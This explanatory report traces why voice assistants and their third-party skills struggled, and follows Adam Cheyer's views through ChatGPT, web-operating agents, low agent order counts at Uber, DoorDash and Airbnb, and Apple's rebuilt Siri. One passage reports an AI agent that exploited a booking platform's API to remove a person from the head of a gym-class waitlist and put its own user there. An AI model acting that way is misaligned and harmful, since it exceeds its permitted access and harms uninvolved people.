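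Nathenson, a director of product management, told Voicebot that developers struggled when "you have to start from scratch every time" and that many voice apps had limited reach because they weren't connected to phones or the web. In the same article, *Google Assistant Actions (Voice Apps) to Sunset, Focus Shifts to Android Apps* (2022), Voicebot's founder, Bret Kinsella, said Google had been moving in this direction since at least 2019. He thought the assistant was becoming a way into other apps rather than a destination of its own. Cheyer had expected assistants to succeed mobile apps, but Google decided to use its assistant to open them.

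Nick Schwab was among the few people making significant money from Alexa skills in 2019. His company, Sleep Jar, later closed its Google action and its Bixby capsule as it launched an Android app. He cited disappointment with the two platforms' capabilities, reliability and adoption.

In November 2022, Fortune (2022) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's devices business had been losing more than $5 billion a year. Amazon was then preparing to cut about 10,000 jobs, with that business hit hardest. The Journal later put the losses between 2017 and 2021 at more than $25 billion, according to GeekWire. Amazon had sold Echos cheaply, hoping owners would shop by voice or pay for other services, but people mostly used free functions such as alarms and weather reports. Mobile World Live reported that a former employee told the Journal, "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built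 a smart timer."

The losses are weaker evidence against Cheyer than Google's closure. They cover all of Amazon's devices, which the company deliberately priced low. They also exclude device owners' spending elsewhere at Amazon, some of which the company internally credited to the devices. A popular assistant can lose money, as many popular websites did in the 1990s. But Amazon would have received a share of the proceeds from a thriving trade in outside services, and it received little.

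### Why outside services did so badly

Cheyer blamed the way companies had built their assistants, which did not give outside services the equal treatment he had called for in 2017. He also objected to having separate assistants in the car, the television and the refrigerator, each with its own record of his preferences. Customer Contact Week Digital reported that he wanted "one assistant in the cloud", with the device as "just a context".

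Separate assistants raised developers' costs, but they can't have been the main problem. A company that built a skill for Alexa had to build another service for Google Assistant. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, compared the situation to a web in which every browser connected to its own private internet. Developers also had to write separate apps for the iPhone and Android, and they did so because the customers were there. Google's voice apps failed even though developers could reach a huge potential audience through Google alone. The Next Web's *The rise of the ubiquitous voice assistant* (2019) noted that Google Assistant was available on more than a billion devices by early 2019.

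Unequal treatment is a better explanation, and it largely overlaps with the common complaint that people could not find or remember skills. Anyone could ask Alexa for a timer, but to use a skill they usually had to know its name. VentureBeat reported that a survey by Dashbot, a company that analyzes conversational software, found that many owners didn't know the words "skill" and "action". In its third annual survey, Dashbot (2019) found that people still had trouble discovering outside services and mostly used the built-in ones. Amazon began letting people start skills from routines, which are sequences of actions set up in advance, so they didn't have to remember the name each time. According to Cutsinger, that had been the most requested feature on Amazon's site for skill developers.

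But discovery cannot explain everything. The people in VoiceLabs's retention figures had already found and tried a skill, and about 94% or more were inactive by the second week. Some may have forgotten the skill's name, since a speaker has no on-screen icon to remind them of it as a phone does. Others may have remembered the skill and decided that it was not worth using again.

In *Chat bots, conversation and AI as an interface* (2016), the technology analyst Benedict Evans argued that menus and icons became popular because people no longer had to know what to type, whereas users of a conversational assistant must guess what they can ask. When an assistant offers five choices, a screen with five buttons is quicker than a conversation. Evans thought language would work well for some tasks, such as changing one item in an order. But dragging a meeting across a calendar may take less effort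 than working out how to ask an assistant to move it.

Evans's argument fits what people did with speakers. Songs, timers and lights need one short command, and the result is immediately obvious. Shopping often requires comparing products, which is tedious by ear, and few people who tried it did it again. Google's return to apps with screens also fits the argument, although Google had a commercial interest in strengthening Android as well. Cheyer had a partial answer in Bixby, which combined speech with a screen, but its small audience makes it a poor test of how much the screen helped.

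Boris Katz, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose work on language contributed to the first assistants, thought the technology itself was inadequate. "These programs are so incredibly stupid," he told Knight (2019) in *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they’re doomed*. He gave the example of a robot helping someone pack. If its owner says that a book won't fit in a box "because it is too small", the robot must know that "it" means the box, but if the owner says "too big", "it" means the book. People work this out from their knowledge of objects, which Katz thought machines lacked.

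Users noticed the weakness, and only 39% in Pew's 2017 survey said their assistant responded accurately most of the time. In Ammari's logs, 11% of the Alexa entries and 17% of the Google Home entries were requests the device had not understood or conversations it had mistaken for commands. The two rates are not comparable because the devices recorded errors differently. People used built-in functions every day despite such errors, which might suggest that language was not to blame.

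Outside services often needed longer conversations, which gave errors more chances to occur. Suppose an assistant handles each remark correctly 89% of the time, and a booking takes five remarks. If errors are independent and the user can't correct them, the booking succeeds only 0.89⁵, or 56%, of the time. At 83% per remark, it succeeds 39% of the time. These figures are illustrative, since real errors were often easy to correct, but an error rate that people tolerate when requesting music could easily ruin the purchase of a plane ticket. Alexa was also badly suited to long exchanges because it chose its answers from a set of prepared responses, according to Fortune (2024).

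The evidence from the 2010s rules out a shortage of assistants or skills as the cause of the failure, and it makes separate assistants on each device an unlikely main cause. It cannot show how much of the failure came from unequal treatment, the limits of conversation as an interface or poor language understanding, because Alexa and Google Assistant had all three problems. Separating their effects would require an assistant that understood language well. Katz doubted that training on ever more text would produce one, but OpenAI, whose early language model he was discussing, released ChatGPT less than four years later.

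## ChatGPT, AI agents and the new Siri since 2022

ChatGPT could follow ordinary conversation far better than the assistants of the 2010s, which surprised Cheyer. He told Jones-Dilworth in 2023 that he was "blown away". NFTs, blockchain and the metaverse had not impressed him, but he thought children would soon be unable to imagine a time before large language models. He was particularly impressed by ChatGPT's programming. When he asked in plain English for changes to a program, it often revised the code correctly, which seemed to him to require some understanding of how programs work. He still described such models as "just statistical text predictors" that often made mistakes confidently.

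Cheyer thinks ChatGPT fits the 2021 date in his ten-plus conjecture, but he considers it incomplete. In 2025 he told Info-Tech Research Group that he was "equally amazed and frustrated" by current systems. He said they lacked a good interface, a design that supports both knowing and doing, and an ecosystem. He thinks these problems are each hard and that companies must solve all three together, so he hoped to see this done within ten years but did not expect it within one.

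### What Cheyer thinks chatbots lack

Cheyer points out that most websites and apps do not work through chat. Someone planning a holiday wants photographs, maps and a timeline, and often has to make decisions with other people. A chatbot may add a row of pictures to its answer, but they scroll out of sight as the conversation continues.

He also thinks conversation is hard for beginners, much as Evans had argued in 2016. The original Siri app therefore let people type and tap as well as talk. Someone who typed "ro" to find a romantic comedy would also see suggestions for rodeos and tea rooms, and so learn that Siri could help with those too.

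Cheyer says the app completed 95% of tasks, though he gave this figure some 15 years later and did not explain how it was measured. Jobs wanted Apple's version to accept only speech. Cheyer says that when a spoken request failed, people felt stupid and went back to the one or two commands they trusted, such as setting a timer. A large language model makes such failures rarer because it can respond to almost anything, but its users must still guess which tasks it can carry out.

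Remembering facts about a user can help an assistant answer questions, but acting for the user can require more. ChatGPT once told Cheyer that a food he had asked about would go well with the "buttery, oaky chardonnays" he likes, which required only a stored fact about him. To change a restaurant booking, it would also need the user's login and a live connection to the restaurant.

Only the business can provide that connection, so Cheyer thinks an ecosystem has to give businesses reasons to provide it, including the control they had on the web and the phone. Users also want a choice, since some prefer Lyft and others prefer Uber. Cheyer says Siri and Viv solved all of this, although neither gained a large ecosystem.

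### Agents that operate websites

AI companies have tried to let their assistants carry out tasks without waiting for businesses to take part. An AI agent such as OpenAI's Operator can open a website, read the page, fill in the forms and click through to the checkout, much as a person would. "I hate that whole approach," Cheyer told Pioneers of AI, a Masters of Scale podcast.

His objection is partly technical. He thinks such agents are slow and unreliable because their makers are forcing tasks into a system designed to answer questions. Without a live connection to a ticket seller, for example, the agent has to work out whether a seat is available from a web page designed for people, and may fail if the page changes.

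His commercial objection is that the agent comes between a business and its customers. If a travel company's customers all send agents, they never see its brand or advertising, and the company has less chance to win their loyalty. The damage would vary widely by business. A restaurant still gets a diner when an agent books the table, but a comparison site funded by advertising earns nothing from a visitor who sees no ads.

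Agents that operate websites have one large advantage over assistants that need businesses to sign up. They avoid the old problem that businesses wait for an assistant to have users, while users wait for it to offer services. Their makers sometimes have the businesses' consent anyway. When OpenAI introduced Operator, it said it was working with DoorDash, Instacart and Uber, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 in *AI 打车，拿到“大结果”了吗？* (2026).

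TechSpot's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking platform's API, which lets other software connect to the platform, then removed the person at the top of the waiting list and put its user there instead. The incident suggests that if businesses offer APIs to assistants, as Cheyer wants, they would also have to restrict what an agent can do through them.

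Cheyer often illustrates the gap between knowing and doing by saying that Siri can text his wife that he will be late, play a playlist or reserve a table, while ChatGPT cannot. He gave this example in 2025 and repeated most of it around the start of 2026. His claim about reservations was already too strong in 2025, since OpenAI had released Operator and Cheyer himself mentioned a post about an AI system buying a pizza.

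The comparison is now partly out of date. Meta launched an agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI launched one called Dots on 29 September. Both companies promote their agents for errands such as ordering food and booking trips. The part about text messages may still hold, because sending one depends mainly on access to the phone and its messaging app. Apple makes Siri, the iPhone and its messaging app, while OpenAI controls neither the phone nor the app.

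### Over a billion users and four rides

OpenAI announced on 29 September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ПРАЙМ's Russian news report *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, repeated the figure on 2 November in an interview with the technology publication Big Technology, as IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

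*Apple Leveraging Apps for AI • ChatGPT vs. Google Search* (Siegler, 2026) quotes more of the interview. ChatGPT had gained 200 million weekly users in 60 days, and OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume at about 20% of Google's. About 250 million people a week used ChatGPT's voice features, including those who only dictated text, so at most about 21% of weekly users held spoken conversations with it. Most people seem to have adopted the conversational assistant by typing, although much of Cheyer's argument was about moments when people can't type.

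A weekly user may ask ChatGPT one question or work with it all day, so these figures don't show how much of people's computing it takes up. They also don't show whether people use it to reach other businesses. Three large companies gave some evidence on that when they reported their results to analysts between 29 October and 5 November 2026. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026), published in Fortune, collects their figures.

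| Service | Period | Orders from outside agents | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber rides | Halloween week | 4 | 320 million, including Uber Eats |
| Uber Eats | Halloween week | About 500 | Included above |
| DoorDash | From the agents' launch to late October | "Maybe several hundred" | Billions a year |
| Airbnb | Daily | A "very non-material number" | Nearly 500,000 a day |

Halloween week was Uber's busiest in October. Outside agents produced about 504 of its 320 million rides and deliveries, or 1.6 in every million.

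Uber's figures cover only completed orders that came from other companies' assistants. They leave out orders made with Uber's own AI tools and attempts that failed, so they can't show how often agents succeed. They may also miss people who planned a trip in a chatbot and finished it in the app. 爱范儿 explains that Uber's connections to ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both send the user to the Uber app to complete the booking. Uber did not say which route its four rides came through. But even if the true number of orders were a thousand times higher, agents would account for only 0.16% of the total.

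### Too early, or no need?

Muse was less than eight weeks old at Halloween and Dots less than five, so people had had very little time to change how they order a taxi. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, called the traction "very, very early and very limited" and hoped there would be more. In *The AI Assistant Wars*, Siegler (2026) thinks people should be persuaded to try the new agents because they can suggest tasks themselves, in a familiar message format, while older assistants waited for people to think of a request. He thinks people will keep using the agents only if they prove useful, for example by saving them money.

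Many people seem to have tried an AI agent. TechSpot reported that Muse reached the top of the American App Store in October. A lack of users is therefore unlikely to explain why only four rides came from agents in a week.

Khosrowshahi's simpler explanation was that the apps are already quick. Ordering an Uber takes a median of 50 seconds, and about three-quarters of trips can start with a single tap because the app predicts the likely destination. Reordering a favorite meal takes 90 seconds. An agent has to interpret the request, get permission and check the details, and it may then send the user to the app anyway. Each confirmation makes a mistake less likely but makes the agent less convenient.

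Airbnb's Brian Chesky argued that booking a holiday is slow and that people often like it that way. He said that 80% of travelers enjoy researching their trips, and that they want to look at photos, compare homes and decide with their companions. Cheyer, who used to work for him, says much the same about travel when he criticizes chat as an interface.

Michael Klein of Talkdesk, a customer service software company, told Fortune that shoppers want to know how an agent will use their credit card information before they hand it over.

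The companies that supplied the figures have a commercial interest in keeping customers in their own apps, and all three are building their own AI tools. Uber Eats can turn a photo of a handwritten grocery list into a filled basket, and Khosrowshahi said these baskets were about twice the average size. People who start from a written list probably buy more anyway, but their use of the tool suggests that some customers welcome AI help inside an app they already use. If every company offers its own assistant, there is less need for the single assistant that Cheyer wanted to connect them all.

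The convenience of apps explains the low number of rides better than the newness of agents does, because even a better agent could save little time on a 50-second task. Newness may matter more for purchases that require long comparison, or for needs the user has not yet noticed, where DoorDash's Tony Xu thinks outside agents could fit best.

The very low number of orders through agents also doesn't clearly support Cheyer's diagnosis, because Uber and DoorDash had cooperated to some extent. Uber had connected its service to ChatGPT and Claude, and DoorDash had built its own connector for ordering through agents.

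The result was very different in China, where Alibaba connected its Qwen assistant to its shopping and payment services during the 2026 Lunar New Year holiday and offered 3 billion yuan in giveaways to people who ordered through it. Alibaba reported more than 120 million orders in the first six days. An assistant can therefore handle orders on this scale when one company controls the chat, the payment and much of the service. But the giveaways gave people a strong reason to try it, and the orders went through Alibaba's own ecosystem, so they are weak evidence of demand for an assistant open to every business. The reported figures also don't show how many people kept ordering this way once they had to pay full price.

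### Apple's rebuilt Siri

Apple has followed Cheyer's approach more closely by building its new assistant, Siri AI, around the apps people already have. Apple first showed many of the features in 2024 but failed to deliver them on time, and in May 2026 it agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit by iPhone buyers. Siri AI uses Google's Gemini models for some tasks.

At its developer conference on 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it would retire SiriKit, the tools that let outside apps handle only certain kinds of request. Developers have roughly two to three years to switch to a newer system, App Intents, before their apps lose their Siri features. Tech Times' *WWDC 2026* (2026) explains how it works. A developer writes the actions an app can perform into its code. When the developer builds the app, Apple's software stores a compact description of these actions inside it, so the phone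 can read what the app can do without opening it. When a user makes a request, Siri chooses an action and sends it to the app, which carries it out and returns the result.

Cheyer's Open Agent Architecture had used the same basic idea. Apple has also added longer exchanges within an app, which make it easier for a user to correct or extend a request. But developers have little reason to support App Intents until enough people use it, and people have little reason to use it until enough apps support it. Apple reportedly signed up Uber, Amazon, YouTube and WhatsApp as early partners.

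Apple began releasing the new Siri on 14 September 2026 as part of iOS 27. Cheyer and Kittlaus discussed it in KSL's *They created Siri before Apple bought it*, a CNN article from that day. Both thought the App Store, the popularity of Apple's devices and the company's emphasis on privacy put it in a good position to bring Siri closer to their original do engine. An assistant that can draw on a person's messages and calendar can answer questions that a general chatbot cannot. In CNN's test of an early version, Siri found a dentist appointment in a confirmation text, though it was answering a question rather than carrying out a task.

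"The whole world is going after this kind of vision," Cheyer said. The technical obstacles are now lower, and CNN's article identifies the technology industry's business model as the next major one. Cheyer had raised a similar concern with Pioneers of AI some months earlier, when he asked how a company could make money and show its brand if an assistant cut it out of the advertising. App Intents only partly solves that problem. A company still runs the service through its own app, but its customers may see much less of the app if Siri does the work.

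On 3 November, Apple went further and released a preview that lets any developer connect an app to Siri. *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026) collects the announcement and developers' reactions. Developers can now define their own actions, such as checking a delivery or placing an order, so a florist is no longer shut out. They can also write "skills", text files that describe how Siri should combine several actions. Users often won't have to name the app. If a ride is under way, for example, Siri can identify which app should handle a request to change the address. This partly solves a problem with Alexa, whose skills people often failed to find or remember.

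Siegler observes that Apple's system relies on apps that people have already installed. Bixby could also suggest services that the user had not yet enabled. Apple's approach is easier for users to understand, since installing an app also makes it available to Siri. But it gives businesses little help in reaching customers who haven't installed their apps. It also keeps apps central to how people use their phones, while other AI companies are working toward assistants that make apps unnecessary.

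Apple will still review apps before they reach the public, so it can decide how much businesses may do through Siri. *AI's Mixed Messages • Siri AI's Potential Developer Problem* (Siegler, 2026) warns that Apple's strained relations with developers could also keep some of them away. iPhone owners in the European Union cannot yet use the new Siri. *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reports that developers can only test their connections internally for now. Apple will start accepting the finished apps in spring 2027.
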